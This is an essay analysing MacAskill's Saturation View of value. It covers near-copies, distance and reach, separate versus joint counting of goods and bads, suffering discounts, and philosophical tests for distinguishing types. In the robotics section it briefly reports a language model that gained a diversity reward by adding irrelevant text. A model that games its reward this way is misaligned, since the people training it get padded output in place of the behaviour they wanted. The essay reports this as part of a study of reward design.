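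Opposite corners score higher than corners on the same side because they share one cell rather than two. If each type lit only its own cell, both pairs would score 1.71, since a rule with sharp types treats all pairs of different types as equally different.

The last row is more awkward because its two types together reach every cell of the grid, so they slightly outscore an even mixture of all eight. With enough wellbeing, a world containing only those two types could get as close as one likes to the maximum of 9. The rule rewards covering the space, and a few well-placed types can do that if each reaches far enough. MacAskill wants reach to be tiny in the full theory for a related reason. Coming close to the best possible world should take an enormous variety of lives or experiences, so a realistic grid would need at least trillions of trillions of cells.

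### Copies and near-copies

To see how the rule treats small differences, suppose that types lie along a line and that equal lengths have equal sizes. Each instance has a reach of 1 and adds one unit of intensity to every type within its reach. With φ(x) = x/(x + 1) and a cap density of 1, the first instance gives a stretch of length 2 a brightness of 0.5, for a value of 1. A second instance at a distance δ from the first adds (1 + δ)/3, up to a maximum of 1.

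| Distance from the first instance | Value the second adds |
|---|---|
| 0 (an exact copy) | 0.333 |
| 0.01 | 0.337 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.667 |
| 2 or more | 1 |

A barely altered copy adds almost exactly as much value as a perfect copy, and the added value rises smoothly as the copy becomes more different. But under sharp types, a tiny change that crossed a boundary would raise the second instance's contribution from 0.333 to 1.

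MacAskill contrasts this with Unification, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's name for the theory that perfectly identical experiences are a single experience. If total value is the sum of the values of distinct experiences, an exact copy of an experience adds nothing, but a copy with a different shade in the background adds nearly as much as the original.

Treating near-copies like copies stops an optimizer from inflating the value of music by adding 98 versions that differ only in an imperceptible hum. When the rule counted each version as a separate type, each had its own ceiling, so the most value that music could contribute became 99 times as large. On the line, if every version lies within 1% of the reach from ordinary music, the stretch that music can light grows by at most 1%, however many versions there are. An optimizer with 100 units of resources would still spend about half on games.

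How small a difference must be to count as trivial depends on how many dimensions the space has. Experiences can differ in emotional tone, complexity, duration and much else. Suppose distance works as in ordinary geometry, sizes are volumes, and each instance covers everything within a fixed distance, its reach. If two instances are a tenth of the reach apart, the regions they cover overlap by 95% in one dimension, but by about 62% in 100 dimensions and 11% in 1,000. In any fixed number of dimensions, a small enough change still produces a near-copy. But when there are very many dimensions, an experience can count as almost entirely new even if its distance from an earlier one is small compared with the reach.

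### Spacing instances along the cheapest dimension

An optimizer can also make its variants different enough to count as new under the rule. Two instances one reach apart no longer count toward each other's exact types, but both still count toward the types in between. At two reaches apart they don't overlap at all, and each has full value. The optimizer's best strategy is then to find the quality that is easiest to vary and space instances along it.

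Suppose the hum under a piece of music can vary in loudness, and the rule's distance measure makes this dimension long enough to fit 99 versions spaced two reaches apart, including ordinary music. If the 98 versions with a hum each yield 0.999 per unit of resources and games yield 0.9, then games' share of a budget of 100 falls from 51% to 1% under the value function x/(x + 1). The rule fails in nearly the same way as before, although no boundary is misplaced.

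The optimizer does face a limit that a list of types didn't impose, because varying the hum covers a region of fixed size, which can hold only so much value. Imagine a space with ten dimensions, each long enough for ten positions spaced two reaches apart. The space has ten billion positions, and varying the hum alone covers ten of them. Once those are nearly full, the optimizer has to vary something else, presumably the next easiest quality to vary. But if it takes 10<sup>36</sup> copies to get halfway to the ceiling, as Forethought has suggested it might, filling those ten positions just halfway would take 10<sup>37</sup> pieces of music.

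A reader of Forethought's announcement raises a more extreme worry. If running the right computation is enough to produce an experience, a designer could keep inventing more complicated computations, each producing a new experience, and value would grow linearly again. This could continue for a very long time, though not for ever, because the total value the space can hold is finite. Another reader, commenting on Forethought's replies, guesses that the number of morally distinct experiences may be around 2 to the power of the number of neurons.

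### The same problem in robotics

Researchers who train robots have dealt with similar exploits. In skill discovery, an agent practises without a set task and tries to learn a variety of behaviours. A common method rewards the agent when a neural network can tell its behaviours apart. *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2022) points out that an agent can get the full reward from tiny differences, such as a simulated ant holding its joints at slightly different angles. The paper proposes rewarding the agent for how far it moves from where it started, measured as a straight-line distance in the space of possible states.

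That stops the agent from relying on tiny differences, but it still favours differences that are easy to make. *Language Guided Skill Discovery* (2024) reports that a robot that maximises straight-line distance tends to wave its arm instead of moving the object in front of it. *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2023) therefore uses a learned distance that stretches the dimensions the agent finds hard to control, such as the positions of objects, and shrinks the easy ones, such as joint angles. *Language Guided Skill Discovery* instead measures differences in meaning, as expressed in language.

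Replacing sharp distinctions with distances has worked well for robots. *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) reports that such methods recently achieved the best results in environments that the agent sees only as pixels. But distances can fail too. When Chen and colleagues also rewarded distance between answers, their language model earned the reward by adding irrelevant text.

The robotics remedy is also hard to apply to valuing worlds. If the rule gave more weight to differences along every dimension that was hard to vary, spacing instances along an easy one would no longer be worthwhile. But the rule would also reward pointless differences that are hard to produce, such as tuning a hum to within a billionth of a hertz. Robot designers can use difficulty as a rough guide because they want the robot to learn to do difficult things.

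### Choosing the distance and the reach

Doubling every distance and every reach changes no scores, so what matters is the reach of instances relative to the distance between types. Increasing the reach from very short to very long takes us from treating nearly every experience as its own type to treating all experiences as the same. In a ten-dimensional space, halving the reach lets roughly 2<sup>10</sup>, or about a thousand, times as many instances fit without overlapping. Disagreements about how finely to divide games into types therefore become disagreements about reach.

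Ecologists face the same choice when they measure the diversity of a community of species. Leinster and Cobbold, in *Measuring diversity*, use the formula D = (∑ p<sub>i</sub>(Zp)<sub>i</sub><sup>q−1</sup>)<sup>1/(1−q)</sup>, where p<sub>i</sub> is the share of individuals in species i, and (Zp)<sub>i</sub> is the average similarity, from 0 to 1, between species i and a randomly chosen individual. The number q sets how much weight common species get. Merging two identical species leaves D unchanged, and merging two nearly identical ones barely changes it. In one example, three completely different species make up 10%, 30% and 60% of a community, and biologists then split the largest into two equal species. At the highest setting of q, diversity doubles from 1.67 to 3.33 if the new species count as completely different, but rises only to about 1.75 if their similarity is 0.9. Because the formula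 uses shares instead of amounts, multiplying every population by a thousand leaves diversity unchanged, whereas on the Saturation View, the larger world would be better. Leinster and Cobbold also allow similarity to fall to zero beyond a chosen distance, much like reach. They accept that there is "no canonical way" to set the similarities, and regard this as an advantage because people may care about genetic diversity for one purpose and functional diversity for another. An ecologist can report several measures, but a planner who has to choose one future needs a single ranking. *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation* (2026) applies Leinster and Cobbold's formula to places in AI-generated images.

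The forum post *unflattening saturationism by computing experience* proposes calculating the distances from a model of experience. Its example is a prisoner in Plato's cave who sees shadows on a wall. He expects each shadow to match his memory, is surprised to the extent that it doesn't, and then moves his memory 45% of the way towards what he saw. Three slightly different trees surprise him by 0.06, 0.09 and 0.04, and then a snake surprises him by 0.72. The sequence of expectations, surprises and memories describes his experience, so one could compare it with somebody else's without a list of types.

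This brings in facts about how minds work, including differences that an outside observer would miss. In the post's example, a prisoner and a scholar both sit in a small room, but the prisoner stares at the wall while the scholar imagines travelling the world. The model still needs a scale, however. It places each shadow on a plane with one axis for danger and another for liveliness. If the danger axis were a tenth as long, the snake would surprise the prisoner by only 0.12, barely more than the 0.09 for the most surprising tree. The author chose the axes and their lengths, and we cannot tell from the calculation whether they are right.

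The Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* objects to drawing such a map in advance. Following John Stuart Mill, it argues that people discover which lives are worth living by trying them, so a theorist can't know where on the map to put lives that nobody has lived yet. It also argues that a map fitted to a theorist's intuitions will give the answers the theorist wanted. MacAskill openly fits the map to considered moral judgements, and people could redraw it as they learned more. The objection is stronger against an optimizer that acts on one version of the map, because by the time people redraw it, the optimizer might have used up resources that a better map would have assigned to something else.

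### Nearly linear at ordinary scales

The choice of distance and reach may make little difference for now. If two populations light regions that don't overlap, the value of both together is the sum of their values. If no instance can light more than a fraction τ of the total value available, n instances can light at most nτ of it. With τ = 10<sup>−24</sup>, ten billion lives could light at most one part in a hundred trillion.

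Actual human lives resemble one another closely, so many of them would overlap at this scale. Near-linearity would then depend on the curve φ staying almost straight until the number of similar lives is astronomical. If lives were instead scattered at random among 10<sup>24</sup> separate cells, overlaps would be rare. The chance that at least two lives shared a cell would be about 1 in 20,000 with ten billion lives, and 39% with a trillion.

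MacAskill counts this near-linearity as a merit because he thinks adding up wellbeing gives roughly the right answers in ordinary situations. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* finds that many non-additive rules agree with some additive rule under certain circumstances. The Saturation View can also become nearly additive when a vast population already exists, since a small addition hardly changes the intensity anywhere. In that case, though, each new experience counts in proportion to the room left around its type.

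While the rule is nearly linear, an optimizer has no reason to space out its instances, because near-copies still earn almost full value.

### When reach multiplies wellbeing

Forethought's summary claims that the view behaves just like total utilitarianism at small scales and with diverse experiences. The formulas in the appendix don't guarantee this, because the kernel isn't normalised. Nothing requires an instance to have a fixed total effect that it divides among the types it reaches. Where φ is almost straight, an instance with wellbeing u adds approximately

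u × ∫ C(s) σ<sub>u</sub>(t, s) dμ(s),

multiplied by the slope of φ at zero. Its contribution is therefore its wellbeing multiplied by how much valuable space it reaches, with nearer types counting for more.

This doesn't show up in the nine-cell grid because each type there divides its wellbeing among its cells. If each type contributed its full wellbeing to every cell it reached, as in the appendix, an experience worth 0.01 units would add about 0.04 in a corner and 0.06 in the middle of a side. The second experience would count 50% more, although it was no better for the person having it. An optimizer under the full theory would look for experiences in parts of the space where many types lie within reach.

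The effect is larger if reach grows with wellbeing, and MacAskill wants good experiences to be able to reach further than barely good ones. Suppose the space has two dimensions and an instance's reach is proportional to its wellbeing. Doubling the wellbeing then doubles the intensity and quadruples the area, so one person with wellbeing 20 counts as much as eight people with wellbeing 10, whereas total utilitarianism would count that person as two. Moving 9 units from one of two people at 10 to the other would raise their combined contribution from 2 × 10<sup>3</sup> = 2,000 to 19<sup>3</sup> + 1<sup>3</sup> = 6,860, even if neither person's type changed. MacAskill's claim that inequality is never an improvement when variety stays fixed is therefore false for this choice of reach.

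A normalised kernel would remove the advantage of a wider reach in small worlds. A wider reach would still help in large worlds, because it would spread intensity more thinly over more types. In the grid, which has this kind of kernel, 12 units score 4 in the middle of a side and 3 in a corner. Even with a normalised kernel, two equally good experiences in a small world count equally only if the cap density is the same around both. Somebody who assigned more potential value to one region would therefore give its experiences priority from the first instance.

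## Whether goods and bads are counted separately

A rule for scoring whole worlds has to cover suffering as well as joy, and it can count them in one total or in two separate ones. Under a linear rule, this choice makes no difference because the bads subtract the same amount either way. But under a rule with diminishing value, it can determine whether a future counts as close to ideal or barely half as good as it could have been.

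*No Easy Eutopia*, an essay by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse in *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025), compares counting goods and bads separately with counting them jointly. Let g be the amount of good in a world and b the amount of bad, in units that cancel one for one under a linear rule. The curve v passes through the origin and flattens towards a ceiling as goods increase. Separate counting gives the world a value of v(g) + v(−b), and joint counting gives it v(g − b).

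In the essay's example, humanity can produce either 10 units of good and 1 of bad, or 5 of good and none of bad. Suppose v(x) = x/(1 + |x|), which extends the curve x/(x + 1) to negative amounts. Both methods score the second option at v(5) = 0.83. Joint counting applies v to the net amount, so it scores the first option at v(9) = 0.90 and ranks it higher. Separate counting applies v to the good and the bad before subtracting, so it scores the first option at 0.91 − 0.50 = 0.41 and ranks it lower. This happens because the single unit of bad falls on the steepest part of its own curve, while the last few units of good add little.

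If the curve treats goods and bads as mirror images, counting them separately lowers the score of every mixed world that is good on balance and raises the score of every mixed world that is bad on balance. For example, a world with 1 unit of good and 10 of bad scores −0.41 if they are counted separately and −0.90 if they are counted jointly. Both effects occur because v(g) is less than v(g − b) + v(b) whenever g is larger than b and both are positive. The same inequality explains why splitting games into chess and Go raised a world's score.

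### One part in 10<sup>22</sup>

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future mostly great if it is at least half as good as the best one humanity could feasibly achieve. They describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion happy people live in our solar system at any time, free and at peace, with very little animal suffering. Many people would expect this future to be mostly great. For that to be true, the good in a single star system must already reach about half of the maximum value.

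Now suppose a civilisation spreads across all 10<sup>22</sup> stars it can reach and uses one part in 10<sup>22</sup> of its resources for bads. That is one star system's worth, so if the curve is symmetric, the bads are halfway to the floor. With amounts measured in star systems, separate counting gives

v(10<sup>22</sup> − 1) + v(−1) ≈ 1 − 0.5 = 0.5,

which is very slightly less than half of what the civilisation could have achieved. Joint counting gives v(10<sup>22</sup> − 2), which is almost exactly 1. The same fraction of the world's wealth today, which MacAskill and Moorhouse put at $400 trillion, would be about 0.000004 cents.

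They also find it plausible that the worst feasible world is much worse than the best one is good. If every amount of bad counted ten times as much, one nineteenth of a star system's worth would bring the future's value down to half.

Raising the ceiling and the floor together leaves more room for error. If it took 10<sup>20</sup> star systems of good or bad to get halfway to either limit, a civilisation could use about 1% of its resources for bads and still be mostly great. But common-sense utopia would then be worth about 10<sup>−20</sup>, and the rule would be nearly linear for anything confined to one galaxy.

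### When a single star tips the balance

Joint counting allows for many bads, but it makes the value of a large future depend on a tiny difference. Suppose a million galaxies contain only bads and another million contain goods that exactly offset them. The total is zero, the same as if humanity had gone extinct. Adding one common-sense utopia around one more star makes this future mostly great, even though nothing has changed around the roughly 10<sup>18</sup> stars in the two million galaxies.

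A total that covered the entire universe would avoid such jumps in practice. The universe is so large, and may contain so many alien civilisations, that humanity could move the total only along a short, nearly straight stretch of the curve. The rule would then act like a linear one, and common-sense utopia would no longer be close to ideal. For it to remain close to ideal, the curve has to apply only to the difference humanity makes. But a rule of that kind can rank a gamble higher than an alternative even though the gamble gives the universe as a whole worse odds of a good outcome.

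If joint counting has no floor, or a very deep one, it may also favour extinction. In one of the essay's examples, the best feasible future is worth 1, extinction 0 and the worst feasible future −10,000. A one-in-10,000 chance of the worst future is enough to cancel out an otherwise certain best one. MacAskill and Moorhouse prefer separate counting without a meaningful floor, but they call it only "perhaps the least implausible" of the bounded views.

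### Three ways to value suffering in the Saturation View

At each location in the space of types, the Saturation View applies the saturation function to positive and negative wellbeing separately, then subtracts the negative result from the positive. Pains and pleasures therefore don't cancel before the function is applied, even if they are of the same type. Forethought's draft considers three ways to treat the negative side: add it up linearly, limit it to the same magnitude as the positive side, or limit it to a larger magnitude.

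Adding up bads linearly counts every victim's suffering in full. But the good in a world then has a limit and the bad doesn't, so even a tiny chance of enough suffering can outweigh anything else. Suppose the best possible world is worth 9, as on the draft's nine-cell grid. Somebody can choose either a world certain to be worth −1,000 or the best possible world with a one-in-a-billion chance of a far worse world instead. Under this rule, the first option is better if the far worse world contains more than about 1.01 trillion units of suffering.

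Very mild suffering can have the same effect. The draft combines the two problems in one example, where a billion galaxies of suffering are better than a billion billion galaxies of bliss plus a one-in-Graham's-number chance of a vast population whose lives are almost worth living. (Graham's number has too many digits to write out in the observable universe.) MacAskill developed the view partly to avoid conclusions like this, so accepting them would remove much of the reason for holding it.

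If the limit on disvalue is larger than the limit on value, some outcomes are so bad that no amount of good can make up for them. For example, if each cell of the grid could hold three times as much disvalue as value, 12 units of suffering in one corner type would subtract 9 from the total. The value of joy can approach 9 but never reach it, so no amount of joy could outweigh that suffering. MacAskill is unsure whether this implication is a problem or an advantage.

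A floor of the same depth as the ceiling, the draft's default, avoids both results. It also makes some suffering count for almost nothing.

### Cheap suffering

On the grid, the first 12 units of suffering in one corner type subtract 3. The next table shows what further suffering of the same type would subtract.

| Suffering already present | Cost of 12 more units | Cost of any further amount, at most |
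|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 4 |
| 12 | 0.43 | 1 |
| 120 | 0.011 | 0.13 |
| 1,200 | 0.00013 | 0.013 |
| 12,000 | 0.0000013 | 0.0013 |

Suppose a world has 12,000 units of this suffering and no joy, and somebody can add one barely good experience, worth 0.005 units, in the centre cell. That improves the score by nearly 0.005. The rule recommends adding it even if doing so also adds another trillion units of the same suffering, since any further amount of that suffering lowers the score by at most 0.0013. Because more suffering of the same type lowers the score so little, an optimizer can also improve its score by making harms more alike.

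A reader of Forethought's newsletter goes further, arguing that it could be good to move infinitely many people from eternal bliss to eternal torment so that one person can eat an M&M, provided that many other people already have the same kinds of bliss and torment and nobody has ever eaten anything like an M&M. Even if intensity were measured with hyperreal numbers, as the draft suggests for infinite worlds, the torment would count as an infinitesimal loss, which the M&M would still outweigh.

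Another reader, commenting on Forethought's announcement, points out that torture is no less bad for the victim because similar torture has happened elsewhere. MacAskill could reply that the discount applies to how much worse the world becomes, not to how much the victim suffers. But people usually think the world gets worse because somebody suffers, so giving that suffering almost no weight needs a stronger justification than giving a repeated pleasure almost no weight.

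In *The Reified Referent*, the critic who imagined the two sealed rooms worries that valuing variety could encourage a wider range of highs and lows, including more severe suffering. This is less of a danger on MacAskill's version, because a deeper low doesn't add variety by itself.

### Diverse Hell and Uniform Hell

If variety makes good worlds better, it might also make bad worlds worse. MacAskill imagines two hells with the same enormous population. In Diverse Hell, each person suffers a different form of torture, and some suffer slightly more than others. In Uniform Hell, everyone is a perfect copy of the worst-off person in Diverse Hell, so there is more suffering in total. MacAskill still thinks Diverse Hell is worse, but he is less confident about this than about his preference for a varied good world over a uniform one.

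Traditional pictures of hell give this some support, since the hells of Dante, Buddhism, Greek myth and Islam mostly contain many different punishments. However, Forethought acknowledges in its draft that the punishments often differ because the sins do. Sisyphus, who has to roll the same boulder uphill for ever, suffers partly because of the repetition.

In the grid, a symmetric rule strongly favours uniformity. If four corner types have 3 units of suffering each, the world scores −4.86. If all the suffering is in one corner type, the world can never score below −4, so the rule counts any amount of it as less bad than 12 units spread over four types.

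The full theory goes further because each type reaches only a tiny part of the space. If that part holds at most 10<sup>−24</sup> of all possible disvalue, Uniform Hell can cancel at most 10<sup>−24</sup> of the best world's value, however many people Uniform Hell contains. Enough copies of just two kinds of joy could outweigh Uniform Hell, if their regions don't overlap and each can hold 10<sup>−24</sup> of the best world's value.

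One reader of the announcement applied MacAskill's argument for variety to suffering, imagining the worst possible torture and another that is very slightly less bad. The reader would rather use only the milder one for ever than alternate the two, and doesn't see why variety would matter. On the Saturation View, that can also be the better choice in small worlds, where the view is nearly linear. But if somebody had to create a vast amount of suffering, the view implies that it would be better to concentrate on one type, even one slightly worse than the alternatives.

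To avoid this problem, MacAskill suggests in Forethought's replies to readers that the view could have many types of good experience but only one type of bad, so that every pain counts equally at every location. Diverse Hell would then be no worse than a uniform hell with the same total suffering, and Uniform Hell as described would be slightly worse than Diverse Hell because it contains more suffering.

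Treating all bads as one type lets a hell of identical victims count against the whole value of the best world. It also means that added suffering counts for little when there is already a lot of suffering of any kind, not just of a similar kind. Suppose one corner of the grid already has 12,000 units of suffering, and somebody adds 12 units in the opposite corner. With separate types, the new suffering subtracts 2.25, because three of the four cells it falls in had none before. If all bads are one type and spread evenly over the nine cells, it subtracts about 0.000007.

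### What this means for farmed animals

Tens of billions of farmed animals live in misery every year, and Forethought thinks their suffering may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing over recent centuries. Many of these animals belong to a few breeds and live in nearly identical conditions. If similar suffering has diminishing disvalue, theirs would be among the first to be discounted.

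The size of the discount depends on how soon the curve bends. Suppose the curve is a rescaled x/(x + 1), and 10 billion similar lives take their type halfway to the floor. After 100 billion such lives, the next one counts 1/121 as much as the first, so preventing a rare pain one hundredth as bad would improve the score more than preventing that life. If it instead takes 10<sup>36</sup> lives to get halfway, the discount after 100 billion is only about two parts in 10<sup>25</sup>. MacAskill prefers a curve that bends this late. With such a curve, the Saturation View treats farming today almost exactly as total utilitarianism does.

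With the earlier bend, the rule also undervalues partial reform. If there would otherwise be 100 billion of these lives in total, preventing the first 50 billion improves the score by only one eleventh as much as preventing the other 50 billion. Animals that have already lived also count toward the total, which reduces how much any reform can improve the score.

If all bads counted as one type, the suffering of farmed animals would not be discounted more heavily than that of people who suffer in more unusual ways. But the animals' suffering would then reduce the disvalue of every other harm, including the torture of a human being.

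### How deep the floor should be

MacAskill considers negative value the strongest argument against the Saturation View, but doubts that any rival avoids the difficulty. Suppose somebody thinks it equally likely that the universe is empty or that it already contains enormous suffering. They can do nothing, or accept a plan that adds one barely good life if the universe is empty and a trillion suffering lives if it isn't. If disvalue has a floor and the existing suffering is close enough to it, the trillion lives add so little disvalue that the plan has the higher expected value. Forethought's draft concludes that one must accept fanaticism, accept that additional suffering can count for very little, or stop maximising expected value.

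Joint counting with a floor creates a problem with gambles instead. A change that is certain to add more bad than good always lowers the score, because the score rises with the net total. Near the floor, though, a gamble with an even chance of adding vastly more suffering and an even chance of cancelling what already exists raises the average score. In a world with 99 units of net suffering, the score is −0.99, while a coin flip between zero and the floor of −1 averages −0.5.

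Making the floor deeper postpones the point at which further suffering counts for little, but it gives more weight to small probabilities. Suppose all suffering is one type and x miserable lives subtract x/(1 + x/D), so that the first life subtracts about 1 and the total never exceeds D. If D is 10<sup>13</sup>, a miserable life still counts 98% as much after 100 billion others, so the suffering of animals farmed over the next few years would count almost in full. But a civilisation spread over 10<sup>22</sup> stars could create 10<sup>22</sup> miserable lives, and the next one would count about 10<sup>−18</sup> as much as the first.

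Keeping that life at 98% requires a D of about 10<sup>24</sup>. Suppose the ceiling on good stays near 10<sup>11</sup> happy lives, which is low enough for common-sense utopia to be mostly great. Then a one-in-10<sup>13</sup> chance of a world near the floor would outweigh the best possible future.

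## What could settle which differences make a new type

Almost everyone would agree that a faint hum that no listener notices doesn't turn a piece of music into a new type of good. It is harder to find a general test that gives this answer and still counts music and games as different types. Sizes and distances don't remove the need for a test, because somebody has to choose them. Philosophers and economists have proposed several tests for related purposes. The 98 humming versions of music, which received almost the whole budget when a rule counted each as a type, are a good case to try them on.

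### Exact copies

The strictest test puts two experiences in the same type only if they are exactly alike. We can use it without deciding which differences matter. It could also explain why repetition adds less value, if an exact copy of an experience isn't an additional experience.

Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, asks whether two brains that are identical down to the last atom have one conscious experience between them (Unification) or two (Duplication). Bostrom could find only one philosopher, Arnold Zuboff, who had explicitly defended Unification. Zuboff (1990), in *One Self*, imagines that you lie unconscious beside your duplicate while somebody swaps the two bodies bit by bit. You don't seem to change places at any single step, yet by the end you seem to have changed places. Zuboff concludes that one person has both bodies and will experience both awakenings. Bostrom replies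 that there can be two identical streams of experience throughout, whichever brain we say has moved.

Bostrom prefers Duplication partly because Unification implies that copying a brain in severe pain causes no further pain, so there would be no reason to object to the copying. Unification also implies that nobody could ever cause pain or pleasure in an infinite universe, because chance would already have produced every possible state of a human brain somewhere. If some brain states were found nowhere else, then under Unification your own brain might start to produce experience at 10:32 tonight, when it entered one of those states, and stop two minutes later.

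Unification would also make it hard to learn from observation. If the radiation left over from the Big Bang has a temperature of 2.7 kelvin, most astronomers across a very large universe will measure 2.7 and only a few will mistakenly measure 3.1, so a reading of 2.7 is good evidence that the temperature is 2.7. But if identical experiences count only once, the two readings are presumably equally common, because each possible experience of either one occurs once.

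The argument about pain is awkward for the Saturation View too, since that view also gives repeated suffering less weight.

Even the number of copies can be unclear. Bostrom describes a computer made of copper wire that runs a conscious program. Slicing every wire lengthwise and insulating the halves would turn it into two computers running the same program. If the insulation leaks, the machine is somewhere between one computer and two, and Bostrom argues that some such cases contain a fractional number of identical experiences.

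The test does badly on the humming music. Suppose each unit of resources produces one experience and exact repeats are worth nothing. Ordinary music is worth 1.0, each of the 98 variants 0.999, and a game 0.9. The best use of 100 units is then one piece of ordinary music, one of each variant and one game, and the game is included only because there are no more variants to add. According to Forethought's replies to readers, MacAskill spent some time trying to base the Saturation View on Unification, but this wasn't the kind of variety he had in mind.

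Copies could also be worth less for purely ethical reasons, even if each one is a separate experience. A commenter on the forum post *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* raises this possibility, and MacAskill's view works this way. One reader of Forethought's newsletter, playing devil's advocate, asked whether someone with an identical twin who lives a very similar life has less moral worth than other people. On MacAskill's preferred late-bending curve, a twin makes practically no difference.

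A commenter on *The Reified Referent* finds Unification plausible for perfect copies, since nothing within an experience could reveal which copy it was, but thinks it would be strange if giving each of a hundred copies one pixel of a slightly different colour raised their combined value from that of one experience to that of a hundred. A trivial change should add a trivial amount of value. This is a good reason to use degrees of similarity, but doing so requires some way of telling that a one-pixel difference is trivial.

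### Natural properties

Perhaps some things are more alike than others, whatever anyone thinks of them. In *Seven Strictures on Similarity*, the philosopher Nelson Goodman shows that we can't find out which by counting shared properties. Take a piece of music, the same piece with a hum, and a game of chess, and suppose that every way of grouping them corresponds to a property. The two versions of the music are together in two of the seven possible groups, the group of just those two and the group of all three. The plain music and the game are also together in two. In general, with n things, every pair shares 2<sup>n−2</sup> of the 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 properties, so by this count no pair is more alike than any other.

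David Lewis answered that most of these properties don't make things alike. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural/Non-Natural Distinction* explains, he accepted that there is a property for every set of actual and possible objects. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), he therefore singled out a small minority of properties as natural, and held that things resemble each other by sharing these. His standard examples came from physics, such as mass and electric charge. Being either a string quartet or a game of chess is not a natural property, so it doesn't make quartets and chess alike.

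This rules out silly resemblances, but it doesn't solve the problem of the hum. A physicist can describe a steady hum in one line, as a regular change in air pressure. Chess and Go differ in rules that people have agreed to follow, and describing those rules in terms of mass and charge would take volumes. If the most natural differences make the best types, the hum has a stronger claim than Go to be a new type. A defender of Lewis could look for natural properties of experiences instead of sounds. An unheard hum would then make no difference, but a new shade on a background object still would, because colour seems about as natural a property as experiences have.

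Goodman also considers giving more weight to important properties, but objects that importance changes with the context. At an airport, a spectator may notice the shape and colour of the bags, the pilot their weight, and the passengers who owns them. In another example, one glass holds water, a second holds hydrochloric acid, which is also clear, and a third holds water turned red by a drop of dye. The two clear liquids look most alike, but a thirsty person would group the two glasses of water together.

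The problem arises even on a single dimension such as pitch. Middle C vibrates about 262 times a second, the D above it about 294 times and the next C about 523 times. Middle C is therefore closer in frequency to D than to the next C. Goodman asks whether it isn't more like the higher C, and many musicians would say it is, since the two notes play the same part in a scale.

Laboratory tests can provide a standard for one quality at a time. If several ways of testing listeners produce nearly the same map of pitches, Goodman accepts distance on the map as a measure of how alike pitches are under those conditions. But the map doesn't show how much a difference in pitch matters compared with a difference in loudness or mood, and the Saturation View needs a distance between whole experiences.

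Similarity between pairs doesn't produce sharp types either. Goodman imagines three discs, one red and blue, one blue and yellow, and one yellow and red. Any two have a colour in common, but no colour appears on all three. People do sometimes agree on when to count two things as the same. Two performances of a symphony, for example, can sound very different and still count as the same work if both follow the score. Goodman points out that in such cases a score, a theory or a purpose determines which features count.

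### Goods that people would swap

Economists usually sort goods into types by the buyer's purposes. Carl Menger, a founder of the Austrian school of economics, argued in 1871 that goods which meet people's needs in exactly the same way are one good, whatever they look like. This test works well for the hum. A listener who can't hear it would swap any version of the music for any other, so all 99 are one type.

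But the answer depends on the need. Stein (2022), in *Individuating Goods on Markets with a View Towards Ethics and Economics*, describes a teenager and a scrap dealer who want to buy the same used car. The teenager wants to drive it, while the dealer would be just as happy with a car that doesn't run. Stein therefore defines a good as an object paired with the description under which somebody wants it. In another example, Timmy wants a Nobel Prize to make his father proud. If two other awards would please his father just as much, Timmy should go after whichever takes the fewest resources to get.

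Music and games are different types of good for someone who wants to hear a tune, but they can be the same type for someone who wants a pleasant evening. A planner who describes the need in the second way will treat music and games as Timmy treats the awards, and spend the whole budget on music. People who disagree about how finely to divide goods can therefore disagree in the same way about how finely to describe needs.

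If having plenty of one good reduces people's desire for another, that suggests the two meet the same need. After a long evening of music, people want less of the humming version too, but their interest in chess may be just as strong. Willingness to swap two goods isn't enough to show that they meet the same need, because a person can be indifferent between a massage and an equally good meal, which meet different needs.

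This measures how people tire of things, which the designer of a digital mind could change. A mind that never tired of music would give no sign that more music and a first game met different needs. An optimizer could also create listeners who heard very faint hums and craved new ones, so each of the 98 variants would meet a need the others didn't.

Small differences can also add up. Suppose each version of a piece of music has a slightly louder hum than the last. Nobody can hear the difference between neighbouring versions, but the loudest hum ruins the music. Each version is then interchangeable with the next, although the first and last are not interchangeable. Any sharp boundary between the first and last has to separate two versions that nobody can tell apart.

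### Something left to learn

Another test, suggested in Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom*, is whether an activity can still teach something new. Yudkowsky applies it only to mid-level activities. Nobody needs new ways of doing something as low-level as breathing, and it would be a disaster to get bored with something as high-level as changing one's beliefs in response to evidence. By this test, Go counts as new to a chess player, who has plenty to learn about it, but a hum the player has never heard before doesn't.

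What there is to learn depends on the learner. Yudkowsky imagines a conscious chess program that finds every game fresh until it can watch its own code running, and then sees the same few procedures repeating. He admits to a small, unreasonable fear that fully understanding intelligence would use up all novelty in the same way. A mind intelligent enough to see chess and Go as examples of one search problem might have little left to learn from the second game, and so might put both in one type. If so, types would merge as minds became more intelligent.

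The test also applies to one learner at a time. In MacAskill's world of identical people, each copy learns chess for the first time and finds it just as absorbing as the others do, so every life can be full of novelty. The copies would be redundant only if novelty meant being new to the whole world. A commenter on Forethought's replies imagines a civilisation that exists only to solve an extremely hard mathematical problem, where a second person who has the same insight as the first contributes nothing new. But most of the experiences people value, such as falling in love, aren't new to the world.

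People also enjoy some things they have little left to learn from. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay doubts that a musician who can fully analyze Bach's Partita No. 2 loses interest in it. Another thinks strawberries eaten every six months may not keep getting less enjoyable.

An optimizer could satisfy the test with endless uninteresting lessons. For example, each of the 98 variants could include a different hundred-digit number for the listener to memorise. Yudkowsky asks for insights rather than facts, which would exclude the numbers, but telling insights from facts requires some judgement of what is worth knowing.

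### Differences worth caring about

It may be better to start with such judgements. The philosopher John Broome proposed a principle of this kind for decision theory in his 1991 book *Weighing Goods*. In his example, Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because refusing to go mountaineering would be cowardly.

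These preferences go in a circle, which is normally a sign of irrationality. Maurice can reply that staying at home is two outcomes, depending on whether he has turned down the trip to the mountains. But if any difference at all were enough to separate two outcomes, people could excuse every circle in this way, and the rule against circular preferences would exclude nothing. Broome therefore counts outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other.

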